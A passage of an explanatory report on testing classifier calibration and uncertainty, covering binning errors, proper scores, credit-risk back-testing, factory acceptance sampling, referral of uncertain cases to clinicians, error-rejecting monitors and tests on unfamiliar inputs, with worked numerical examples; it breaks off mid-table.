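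The ECE can also miss large errors, because opposite errors within a bin cancel out, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose a plant tests its defect probabilities on 10,000 castings with 15 bins of equal width. The lowest bin runs from 0 to 0.067 and contains all the parts:

| Stated defect probability | Parts | Expected defects | Actual defects | Actual rate |
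|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9,000 | 18 | 54 | 0.6% |
| 0.04 | 1,000 | 40 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Whole bin | 10,000 | 58 | 58 | 0.58% |

The ECE is zero, but every decision is wrong at the plant's shipping threshold of 0.005. The plant ships the 9,000 parts it should check and checks the 1,000 it should ship.

More bins would reveal this error, but they would also leave fewer cases in each bin and raise the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model. No number of bins avoids both problems. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can reliably estimate the squared version of the ECE without further assumptions. If every case has a slightly different score, the tester sees only one outcome per score and has to assume that cases with similar scores have similar risks.

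### Alternatives to fixed bins

The simplest improvement is to give every bin the same number of cases. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) explains that this reduces the bias because equal-width bins can be almost empty, which makes their accuracy hard to estimate. In the casting example, ten bins of 1,000 parts would separate the two groups. But each bin would contain only about six defects, which is consistent with a true defect rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.3%. When defects are rare, the precision of the estimate depends far more on the number of defects than on the number of parts.

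The ordinary ECE also covers only the class the model chose. Harris and colleagues describe the adaptive calibration error, which sorts each class's probabilities into bins of equal count and averages the gaps over all bins and classes. The ten skin lesions in the first section had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Seven of the ten were harmless moles, matching the 0.7, so the ordinary ECE is zero. The gaps for the other benign growth and melanoma are both 0.1, so the adaptive error, averaged over the three classes, is 0.067.

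Smooth calibration error uses no bins. For each probability, it averages the differences between outcomes and predictions over nearby cases, within a range set by the software, and gives the closest cases the most weight. A tiny change in a prediction therefore changes the result only slightly, whereas the same change can move a case into another bin and make the ECE jump. According to Harris and colleagues, a smooth error of 0.03 means that some correction would make the model perfectly calibrated while changing its probabilities by no more than 0.03 on average.

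*V-ECE* (2026) removes the ECE's upward bias by using separate data to find the direction of the error and to measure its size. A tester could use half the cases to judge whether the confidence is too high or too low in each region, then measure the gap in that direction on the other half. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the directions found in the first half are noise, and the gaps in the second half average to zero. Wrong guesses about the direction can only lower the estimate on average, so this method tends to understate the error.

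The Estimated Calibration Indices measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) reports that they are less biased than the ECE on average but still tend to overestimate the true error.

Testers should be more careful with the uncertainty calibration error, which compares the entropy of a model's predictions with its error rate. A two-class model that gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its entropy is 0.47 and its error rate is 0.10, so this measure shows a gap of 0.37. Harris and colleagues describe simulations in which well-calibrated predictions scored poorly on this measure. They prefer a newer one, the variation calibration error, which compares the predicted entropy with the entropy of the observed outcomes.

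Dimitriadis and colleagues' isotonic method would also detect the error in the casting example. Because the parts with the higher score had the lower defect rate, the method would pool the two groups and compare each group's stated probability with the combined defect rate of 0.58%. The gaps would be 0.4 and 3.4 percentage points, but the pooled rate would not show that the higher-scoring parts were safer.

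### The Brier score and log loss

None of these calibration measures can expose the base-rate loan model as useless. Proper scores can, because they reward discrimination as well as calibration. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), the two most common ones average these quantities over all cases:

- Brier score: (p − y)²
- Log loss (the cross-entropy used in training): −log p if the event happens, and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't

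Lower values are better for both. The Brier score is the squared error that the first section split into calibration and refinement. Splitting the refinement part again gives three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

The uncertainty part is r(1 − r), where r is the overall frequency of the event, so it's the same for every model tested on the same cases. The discrimination part measures how much the event's frequency in groups with different scores differs from r. Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate the parts using isotonic regression, so the results don't depend on an arbitrary choice of bins. The table shows these measures for the three loan models from the first section.

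| Measure | Inflated model | Base-rate model | Two-group model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin per score | 0.645 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.21 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Log loss | 1.63 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

The base-rate and two-group models have equally good ECEs, but the two-group model does better on both proper scores. The inflated model does worst on both, although it would be the best of the three after recalibration. A bank that looked only at the total score might discard the inflated model, so it should also look at the parts of each score.

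For rare events, log loss is more sensitive than the Brier score. In the earlier example, castings with a stated defect probability of 0.004 had a true rate of 2%. Compared with stating the correct 2%, this error raises the Brier score by only 1.3%, from 0.0196 to 0.0199, but raises log loss by 17%, from 0.098 to 0.114. But a few cases can dominate the log loss, and it becomes infinite if a classifier gives a defect a probability of exactly zero.

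### Calibration and decision curves in medicine

Medical statisticians often summarize calibration with an intercept and a slope. They convert each predicted risk p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and use the test data to fit

log-odds of actual risk = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk.

The slope b is ideally 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. With b = 0.6 and a = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of 15%, and those with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 79%. To get the calibration intercept, statisticians fix b at 1 and fit only a, which is ideally 0. A positive value means the predictions are generally too low. With an intercept of 0.5, a predicted 5% corresponds to an actual 8%, and a predicted 20% to 29%.

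This is the same kind of equation as in Platt scaling, but here it is used to measure the error instead of correcting it. Both numbers can be ideal even when the predictions are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends. Researchers therefore also draw a calibration curve with a confidence band. The curve is usually a smooth version of the reliability diagram.

A decision curve shows whether using the model would help patients. For a treatment threshold t, the net benefit is

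(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t).

The last factor is the ratio of the harm of treating a healthy patient to the benefit of treating a sick one, which is 1/19 at a threshold of 5%. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The table compares two models that rank the patients in the same order, but one model's predicted risks are much too low.

| Strategy at a 5% threshold | Patients treated | With sepsis | Net benefit |
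|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 0.011 |
| Calibrated model | 300 | 50 | 0.037 |
| Model with risks too low | 15 | 10 | 0.010 |

The calibrated model provides the same benefit as finding 37 sepsis patients in every 1,000 without treating anyone unnecessarily. The other model has the same AUROC, but at this threshold it does slightly worse than treating everyone. The full decision curve repeats the calculation for a range of thresholds, because doctors may weigh the harm of treatment differently.

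Test results from the same patient can't be treated as independent. Suppose a skin app is tested on 1,000 photographs, five from each of 200 patients. If the app is always right or always wrong about all five, the test provides only as much information as one photograph from each patient, and the correct confidence interval is 2.2 times as wide as the usual formula gives. The FDA warns that ignoring this makes the intervals too narrow. One remedy it lists is the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random samples of the data. Each sample should be drawn by patient, keeping that patient's five photographs together.

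### Back-testing default rates in banks

Suppose a bank gives 1,000 borrowers a default probability of 1%, and 16 of them default within a year instead of the expected 10. The Jeffreys test measures how plausible the stated 1% still is. It starts from a prior that assumes very little about the true default rate. After D defaults among N borrowers, the plausible rates follow a

Beta(D + ½, N − D + ½)

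distribution, which here is Beta(16.5, 984.5). The p-value is the share of this distribution that lies below the stated probability, about 0.04 in this case. In other words, there is about a 4% chance that the true rate is 1% or less. With the common cut-off of 5%, the bank would conclude that its estimate is too low. If 15 borrowers had defaulted, the p-value would have been about 0.06 and the estimate would have passed.

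The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) tell banks to run this test on every rating grade and on the whole portfolio, and to report the p-values. The larger banks that the ECB supervises directly must report validation results for all their approved internal models, according to the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024). If each test has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct estimate, a bank with ten grades has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

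The test is one-sided, meaning it only checks whether default probabilities are too low. The ECB applies it to the final probability, including any safety margin and legal minimum. If a bank's best estimate is 0.8% and its margin raises this to 1%, the ECB tests the 1%, so a pass does not show that the best estimate is right. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) found that the default probabilities European banks reported for small and medium-sized companies were on average 1.5 times the actual default rates. Most of these estimates would pass a one-sided test, but a bank that used them to set interest rates would overcharge many borrowers.

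The Jeffreys test also assumes that borrowers default independently, but a recession makes many of them default together. Suppose the default rate in one grade is 0.6% in four years out of five and 2.6% in the fifth. The long-run average is 1%, so a stated 1% is correct. In the bad year, 1,000 borrowers would produce 26 defaults on average and almost certainly at least 16, which is enough for the test to reject 1%. The test therefore rejects the correct estimate about one year in five, instead of at most one in twenty.

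*Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* explains when it is more reasonable to assume that defaults are independent. If a model's probabilities already reflect the current state of the economy, for example through the unemployment rate, they account for most of the movement that defaults share, and the remaining variation may be close to independent. This does not hold for the long-run averages that European capital rules require.

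Casellina and colleagues measured how much the assumption of independent defaults matters, using data that the European Banking Authority collected between 2017 and 2024. The binomial test, which gives nearly the same results as the Jeffreys test, flagged up to 16.7% of loans to small and medium-sized companies, by value, as having default probabilities that were too low. The share fell to about 3% after they allowed for defaults that move together and for bad years that tend to follow one another. Raising the probabilities that failed would reduce the banks' main capital ratio by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points. A bank that fails the simple test in a recession should therefore check the result with a test that corrects for these patterns before it rebuilds its model.

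Folpmers (2022), in *Model Validation for Credit Risk*, calls the Jeffreys test the most important test of calibration in credit risk, but warns that it can give counterintuitive results for grades with very few defaults. Suppose a grade has 100 borrowers and a stated default probability of 0.1%. If nobody defaults, the p-value is only about 0.35, which means that, under the test, the estimate is still more likely than not to be too low. If one borrower defaults, the p-value falls to 0.02 and the estimate fails, although a correct 0.1% would produce at least one default about one year in ten. The bank can combine several years of data, but those years are not independent either.

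### Acceptance tests in factories

Factories test a gauge by having several people measure the same parts several times, and an attribute-agreement study tests judgements such as "sound" or "defective" in the same way. The classifier and several inspectors each judge the same parts two or three times, without seeing earlier answers, and the plant compares the answers with a more reliable reference. For castings, the reference could be an X-ray or a cut through the part.

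Suppose the reference shows that 20 of 100 castings are defective. The classifier finds 18 of them and wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 sound ones, so it agrees with the reference on 94% of the parts. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most parts are sound. Given how often each calls a part defective, two unrelated judges would agree 66.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure in these studies, gives the share of the remaining agreement that the classifier achieved:

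(0.94 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.82.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But this study can't show whether a stated probability of 2% is right, because the plant deliberately included a much higher proportion of defective parts than ordinary production contains. To check that, the plant needs a random sample of ordinary production.

VDI's *Industrielle Bildverarbeitung* (2020), a guideline from Germany's association of engineers, notes that no established measures exist for vision systems that classify parts, although they do for systems that measure them. It describes several acceptance tests, including one with a fixed set of sample parts and one with a statistical sampling plan. These tests apply only to systems whose decision limits stay constant, which excludes classifiers that keep learning during use. According to a draft standard described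 by the standards publisher DIN Media (2023), the tests are also impractical for surface inspection.

To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of the parts its classifier scores as safe are defective, a plant has to inspect 598 of those parts, chosen at random, and find no defects. If the true defect rate were 0.5%, the chance of finding no defects in n random parts would be 0.995ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 598.

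A good classifier can easily fail this test. If its true defect rate is 0.2%, well below the limit, the chance of finding no defect in 598 parts is only 30%. The plant can improve the odds by inspecting more parts and allowing a few defects:

| Defects allowed | Parts to inspect | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 30% |
| 1 | About 950 | 43% |
| 5 | About 2,100 | 75% |
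| 10 | About 3,400 | 92% |

All four plans give the same protection against a classifier with a 0.5% defect rate. The plant has to choose one in advance, because a bad classifier gets several chances to pass if the plant starts with 598 parts, finds a defect and then keeps inspecting until the results are good enough to pass.

The calculation is correct only if the inspection finds every defect. If the inspection misses one in ten, a true defect rate of 0.5% looks like 0.45%, and the plant needs about 665 parts with no defect found instead of 598.

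### Classes, subgroups and individual patients

Overall figures can hide an error in one class, as with the melanomas in the first section. Suppose a smartwatch classifies 1,000 recordings. It reports "no atrial fibrillation" for 900 with 95% confidence, and 96% of those reports are correct. It reports atrial fibrillation for the other 100 with 85% confidence, but only 70% of those reports are correct. The average confidence is 94.0% and the accuracy is 93.4%, so overall calibration looks excellent even though the atrial fibrillation reports are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

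Desai and Bench note in *Evaluating uncertainty calibration in deep learning* that developers often overlook calibration for each class. A July 2026 guide by Harris and colleagues, from European measurement institutes and universities, summarizes tests of several uncertainty methods for detecting atrial fibrillation from pulse signals. In these tests, recalibration gave reliable probabilities overall but poor ones for individual classes, with a bias towards the more common class.

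They advise developers to first consider how a clinician will use the result. A diagnosis may depend on a single recording, but they acknowledge that there is no robust way yet to measure the reliability of an individual prediction. Until there is, they recommend checking calibration at different confidence levels and in each class, drawing reliability diagrams, and choosing the model version that best balances calibration and accuracy.

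Comparisons between subgroups need care because the ECE rises as the group gets smaller. With 15 bins and 80% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.04 on 1,000 younger patients and about 0.12 on 100 older ones. A hospital comparing these figures would wrongly conclude that the model was worse calibrated for older patients. For a small group, it is better to compare the average predicted risk with the observed frequency and give a confidence interval. With 100 patients and a risk of 20%, the interval is about ±8 percentage points, so the hospital could detect only large errors.

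### When the correct answer is uncertain

All these tests compare probabilities with recorded outcomes. A bank usually knows whether a borrower has defaulted, but a hospital may have only the opinions of specialists who disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* shows that recalibrating to the majority opinion can then make the probabilities worse.

Its simplest experiment uses artificial data with three groups of cases. Annotators agree on the outer two groups, but in the middle group 70% choose one class and 30% another, so the majority label there is always the same. The researchers measured the ECE both against the majority label and against labels drawn at random in proportion to the annotators' choices.

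| | ECE against majority labels | ECE against randomly drawn labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before temperature scaling | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| After temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |

Temperature scaling cut the error measured against the majority labels by two thirds. The fitted temperature of 0.62 raised the classifier's confidence, even though the annotators were divided on the middle group. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which would have prevented this increase in confidence, but the error measured against the random labels would have stayed at 6.26%.

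The better solution is to keep the individual opinions. On four sets of images and texts, fitting the correction to all the annotators' labels gave an ECE 55% to 87% lower than ordinary temperature scaling, measured against randomly drawn labels. Temperature scaling with one randomly chosen opinion per case worked about as well as with the full set. A hospital that already has several readings of each scan can therefore fix much of the problem by fitting the correction to those readings instead of to their majority vote. The evidence is weaker for medicine because the disagreement between dermatologists was simulated on both sets of skin images.

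The share of specialists who choose a diagnosis can also differ from the probability of disease. If six of ten dermatologists call a lesion melanoma, a classifier that gives 60% matches their opinions, but biopsies might find melanoma in 30% or 90% of such lesions. A hospital that wants to predict disease should therefore test the classifier against biopsy results or later outcomes where it can. Doctors don't biopsy every harmless-looking mole, so the hospital also needs follow-up data on patients who had no biopsy, or its test will cover only the suspicious cases.

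## Testing whether uncertainty flags errors and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can be well calibrated on familiar data even if its uncertainty is no higher when it is wrong. The base-rate loan model, for example, gave every applicant the same score. Testers therefore also have to check whether uncertainty is higher for wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs, and whether this still holds when conditions change.

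### Risk-coverage curves

Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. To draw a risk-coverage curve, the tester ranks the test cases by the classifier's confidence, highest first, and calculates the error rate for the first case, the first two, and so on. The table shows these error rates for ten invented skin photographs.

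| Rank | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | Right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | Wrong | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | Right | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

If the clinic refers 20% of the photographs, the classifier decides the first eight and gets one wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to 12.5%. To catch the error in fifth place, the clinic would have to refer at least 60%.

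The area under the curve is the average of the ten selective risks, 0.116. A perfect ranking would put the three errors last and have an area of 0.065, while random rankings would average 0.30. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the expected risk at a randomly chosen coverage. A clinic's coverage depends on how many dermatologists it has, so the clinic should read the curve at its own coverage and use the area only to compare methods.

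The area under the risk-coverage curve is flawed even for comparing methods. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it gives too much weight to the most confident errors. If ten cases are ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 0.29 to the area and an error in last place adds 0.01. A classifier whose only error is in first place therefore gets a larger, and so worse, area (0.29) than one with four errors in places six to nine (0.17).

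Traub and colleagues suggest dividing the errors by all the cases instead of only those the classifier decides. The area under this curve is the average share of all cases that end in an undetected error. It is 0.10 for the classifier with one error and 0.14 for the one with four, so the order reverses. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence measures on six datasets, and the change altered the ranking of the measures on five of them. But neither area is enough for a clinic to choose between the two classifiers, because which one is better depends on the coverage. At 50% coverage, the classifier with one error gets 20% of its decisions wrong and the one with four gets none wrong. At 80% coverage, the figures are 12.5% and 37.5%.

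Many studies instead report the chance that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a right one. For the ten photographs, this is true of 18 of the 21 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, or 86%. This measure does not depend on how many errors there are, so a classifier that gets half its cases wrong would score 100% if those were its least confident answers.

A real test needs far more than ten cases. If a classifier classifies only 800 of 1,000 photographs and gets 40 wrong, its error rate on those 800 is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.7% to 6.7%.

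### How many errors, and which ones

Each further batch of referrals usually catches fewer errors than the one before. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* reports accuracy of 89.7% without referral, 93.2% when doctors take the 10% most uncertain images, and 95.1% when they take 20%. In every 1,000 images, the first 100 referrals would catch about 42 errors and the next 100 about 22. About 39 errors would remain among the other 800, including some made with high confidence.

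The overall error rate can also hide missed disease. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier on images of the digestive tract whose resolution differed from that of its training images. The classifier's accuracy was 68.3% on all the images and 85.2% on the most confident quarter. Most of the gain came from healthy patients. Specificity rose from 84.5% to 98.5%, but sensitivity rose only from 46.1% to 61.1%, so the classifier still missed nearly four in ten abnormal cases in that quarter. A hospital should draw separate curves for missed disease and false alarms.

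### Two devices that discard different numbers of images

A low error rate is hard to interpret without the coverage. The FDA's draft guidance illustrates this with two imaginary devices, A and B, that detect a skin disease from phone photographs. Both use the same diagnostic model, but A rejects more photographs as poor in quality. A looks more accurate, possibly because some of the photographs that only it rejects are good pictures of difficult cases. The table adds invented numbers for 1,000 photographs.

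| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs discarded | 200 | 50 |
| Photographs classified | 800 | 950 |
| Errors | 32 | 76 |
| Error rate | 4% | 8% |
| Accuracy if every discarded photograph counts as an error | 76.8% | 87.4% |

A supplier could advertise A as having half the error rate of B, although both use the same model. B does better on the worst-case figures in the last row, but these probably overstate A's errors, because A would have classified some of its discarded photographs correctly. Comparing the devices at the same coverage is fairer. Suppose B also sets aside its 150 least confident answers, and 52 of them are wrong. B then makes 24 errors in 800 photographs, or 3%, so its confidence identifies difficult cases better than A's quality filter does.

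Something similar happened with networks that outline liver tumours on scans from an unfamiliar dataset. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, the average overlap with the true outline (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.37 to 0.52 when the researchers set aside the least confident 30% of cases. Two thirds of those cases had tumours smaller than 5 millilitres, and in 22 of the 35 the network had marked no tumour at all. Excluding only those 22 raised the overlap to 0.45, so a simple rule gave more than half of the gain. A hospital should know that the confidence threshold mostly sends small tumours to a radiologist, though that may be sensible.

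### Referring cases to clinicians

A risk-coverage curve leaves out the mistakes that people make after referral, which add to the total as the inspectors' mistakes did in the factory. Dermatologists may also make more mistakes on referred photographs than on ordinary ones, because they see only the hard cases. The clinic should therefore measure their accuracy on referred photographs.

Google DeepMind (2023) and Google Research developed CoDoC, an early system that took clinicians' accuracy into account. CoDoC learns from past cases with the classifier's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It finds the scores at which the clinicians were more reliable than the classifier, and refers new cases with those scores to clinicians. On a large set of British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, missed no more cancers, and cut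 the clinicians' workload by 66%.

For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial classifiers. With the other two, no referral rule based on the confidence score could have made a significant difference. The tests used stored records, and Google DeepMind described the medical settings as hypothetical.

Later studies support the general idea. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 mammograms. The classifier decided a case only when its uncertainty was low, as it was for 38% of the mammograms, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers set the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half.

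| Per 1,000 mammograms | Two radiologists | Classifier with referral |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The classifier's AUROC was 0.96 on the mammograms where its uncertainty was low and 0.87 on the others, so its uncertainty identified the harder cases. This study also used stored images. In practice, the classifier alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, and RSNA notes that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

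*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* builds on CoDoC's approach. In the study, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the classifier was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. Combining them reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

A prospective trial of mammography gives stronger evidence for partial automation but doesn't test uncertainty. According to the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer institute, the trial enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and assessed each mammogram in two ways, by ordinary double reading and by a strategy in which software classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the software strategy excluded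 two thirds of the mammograms from human reading and raised both cancer detection and recalls by about 15%. The software sorted women by their risk of cancer, so under that strategy no radiologist would have read a mammogram that it confidently but wrongly classified as low-risk.

### Referral can widen gaps between groups

Referral usually raises average accuracy, but accuracy may rise little or even fall for some groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of photographs, texts and chest X-rays. In each dataset, the classifiers could rely on a misleading clue that worked for most cases but failed for a minority.

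On a dataset of sentence pairs, referring half the cases raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75% and in the next-worst group from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On a dataset of portraits used to test hair colour recognition, accuracy in the worst group fell as referrals increased.

The X-ray task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients need the classifier most because they may be undiagnosed and untreated. But referral only slightly raised or lowered accuracy in the X-ray group where it was lowest.

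Jones and colleagues explain these results using each answer's margin, which is its confidence on a scale where 50% counts as zero, made positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Referral removes the cases with margins near zero. The table shows the effect in three invented groups when the classifier refers every case with a margin between −1 and 1. Each group's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

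| Average margin | Accuracy without referral | Accuracy with referral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

In the last group, referral removes 74% of the right answers and only 62% of the wrong ones, because the wrong answers tend to have higher confidence. Jones and colleagues prove that for a family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, accuracy without referral determines whether referral helps or harms.

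This suggests that developers should reduce differences in accuracy between groups before they add referral. When the researchers trained classifiers to have similar accuracy in every group, referral improved accuracy for all of them. That training method requires a group label for each training case, which hospitals and banks don't always have.

Coverage can also differ between groups. In the Dutch study, the classifier was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Two radiologists would still read their scans as usual, so these women would lose little. But if a bank refers 10% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones for manual review, the self-employed will wait longer for a loan even if every decision is right. An organization should therefore report the error rate and coverage for each group at the threshold it will use.

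### Safety monitors for black-box classifiers

A buyer who can't look inside a supplier's classifier can add a separate program that rejects doubtful answers. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of one such program, SPROUT, with more than 20 classifiers on 35 datasets. The data included network attacks, hard disk failures, fake fingerprints and photographs.

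SPROUT needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It calculates several measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the classifier's probabilities and whether other classifiers give the same answer. A second model, trained on errors that many classifiers made on other datasets, uses these measures to accept or reject the answer.

The best result was for logistic regression on a set of network traffic. The classifier got 22.63% of cases wrong, and SPROUT rejected 22.64% of cases, including every error. For AlexNet, an older image network, SPROUT cut undetected errors on photographs of food from 16.7% to 3.3% of all cases. It made only a small difference on photographs of flowers and faces. It at least halved the errors of classifiers trained without labels, but left many undetected on data from a power plant.

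The perfect result is less impressive than it looks because SPROUT checked the answers with classifiers that included XGBoost and random forests, which usually do better than logistic regression on this kind of data. A company that can run them might do better to switch to one of them than to reject more than a fifth of its classifier's answers. In some other cases, many rejections were unnecessary. When a neural network called TabNet classified another set of network traffic, SPROUT rejected about as many answers as TabNet got wrong but missed many of the errors, so a large share of the rejected answers must have been right.

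Agreement with other classifiers was the most useful signal. By a standard measure of importance, it accounted for more than half of the image monitor's decisions, while the classifier's own confidence accounted for 18%, and for 3% with tabular data. The extra classifiers are also the main reason SPROUT multiplied the running time by four or five. On the factory camera from the earlier example, 20 ms per part would become 80 to 100 ms, and only 33 ms is available.

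Khokhar and colleagues tested whether the monitor rejects wrong answers, mostly on new cases from the datasets used to train the classifiers. A factory would need a separate test for matt castings.

### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

To test whether uncertainty flags unfamiliar inputs, the plant needs a set of familiar inputs and a set of unfamiliar ones, neither used for training or tuning. It calculates the classifier's uncertainty on each input and measures how well the uncertainty separates the two sets, usually by the AUROC (here, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one).

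The plant also needs to know the false alarm and detection rates at the threshold it will use. If the threshold flags 50 of 1,000 familiar glossy castings and 70 of 100 unfamiliar matt ones, the false alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 70%. Research papers often report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but they differ on whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs count as "positive". A buyer who reads "false positive rate at 95%" should check which definition the supplier uses.

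These rates don't show what share of flags will be correct in daily use. If 10 of the plant's 10,000 daily castings are matt, the threshold will flag 7 of them and about 500 glossy ones, so only about 1.4% of the flagged parts will be unfamiliar. The false alarms alone will refer about 5% of all castings, out of the 8% the plant allowed.

The result also depends on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data. They range from near inputs, which resemble it closely, to far inputs, which have little in common with it.

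| Classifier | Far input | Near input |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | X-ray of a hand | Chest X-ray from a new scanner |
| Castings | Picture of an empty conveyor belt | Casting made from a new alloy |
| Loan applications | Form with the age in the income field | Applicant with a new kind of job |

A supplier can report an AUROC of 0.99 by testing a chest-image classifier on images of hands, but this wouldn't show whether it can detect images from a new scanner. Simple checks on the file or form can catch many inputs that differ greatly from the training data. Unfamiliar inputs closer to that data are harder to detect and more likely to arrive unnoticed.

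Developers can test a classifier on unfamiliar inputs that resemble its training data by leaving one type of case out of training. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes a classifier trained on four of five subtypes of breast cancer. Its average entropy was 0.133 on those four and 0.271 on the fifth. The paper treats this as a usable warning signal, but the average can double even when most unfamiliar cases have low entropy. Suppose every case has an entropy of either 0.05 or 0.88. The averages would roughly match the reported ones if 10% of familiar cases and 27% of unfamiliar cases had the high value. The other 73% of unfamiliar cases would have the same low entropy as most familiar ones, so the researchers should also report a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

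Classifiers can even be less uncertain about a new subtype than about most other unfamiliar inputs. One research team trained neural networks to use a cancer's gene activity to identify where it began. The training data had no cases of acral melanoma, a skin cancer of the palms, soles and nail beds. All four methods classified all 40 acral melanoma samples as ordinary skin melanoma, with less uncertainty than for any other new cancer type. The mistake is understandable because the two cancers are closely related, but a threshold on uncertainty would not have caught it.

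Conversely, a classifier may be right about an unfamiliar input. If it reads images from a new scanner as accurately as those from the old ones, flagging all the new images creates needless work for radiologists. The tester should therefore record both whether the classifier was right about each near input and whether the system flagged it. The most important figure is the share of near inputs that the classifier got wrong and the system did not flag.

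### Stress tests under changed conditions

A stress test measures calibration and referral again on data that differ from the training data in a known way. A hospital can hold back all the data from one site or one make of scanner. A bank can train its classifier on loans made up to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023. Both are better than a random split because a random split puts cases from the same hospital or year in both the training and test sets.

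The endoscopy study shows how much the split can matter. When the researchers divided the digestive-tract images at random, the classifier was right about every image in the quarter it was most confident about. When the test images had a different resolution, its accuracy on the most confident quarter was 85.2%.

Testers can also degrade the inputs gradually, for example by adding more and more blur. The FDA notes that image classifiers can be sensitive to small shifts, rotations, lighting changes and random noise, especially in phone apps. The table shows an invented test of a retinal classifier that refers every scan it classifies with less than 90% confidence.

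| Blur | Accuracy on all scans | Average confidence | Referred | Errors among scans it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 20% | 3% |
| Mild | 88% | 90% | 25% | 5% |
| Moderate | 75% | 85% | 35% | 12% |
| Severe | 55% | 78% | 45% | 30% |

The classifier's confidence falls as the blur increases, and the share of scans it refers more than doubles. A test that checked only for these changes would pass the classifier, even though its confidence falls too slowly and the error rate among the scans it doesn't refer rises tenfold.

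Ovadia and colleagues made this kind of test widely known in 2019 by comparing many uncertainty methods on data increasingly different from the training data. Recalibration on familiar data was inadequate under these conditions, while methods that average several models did well. Gheiji and colleagues cite the work as evidence that uncertainty estimates can get worse when the inputs change.

Many medical studies still omit such tests. Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, reviewed 78 studies of classifiers that recognize the standard views in pregnancy scans, such as the fetal brain or thigh bone. Each study examined uncertainty or ways to explain the classifier's answers, so these studies should be more likely than most to report calibration.

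| What the studies reported | Studies out of 78 | Median result |
|---|---|---|
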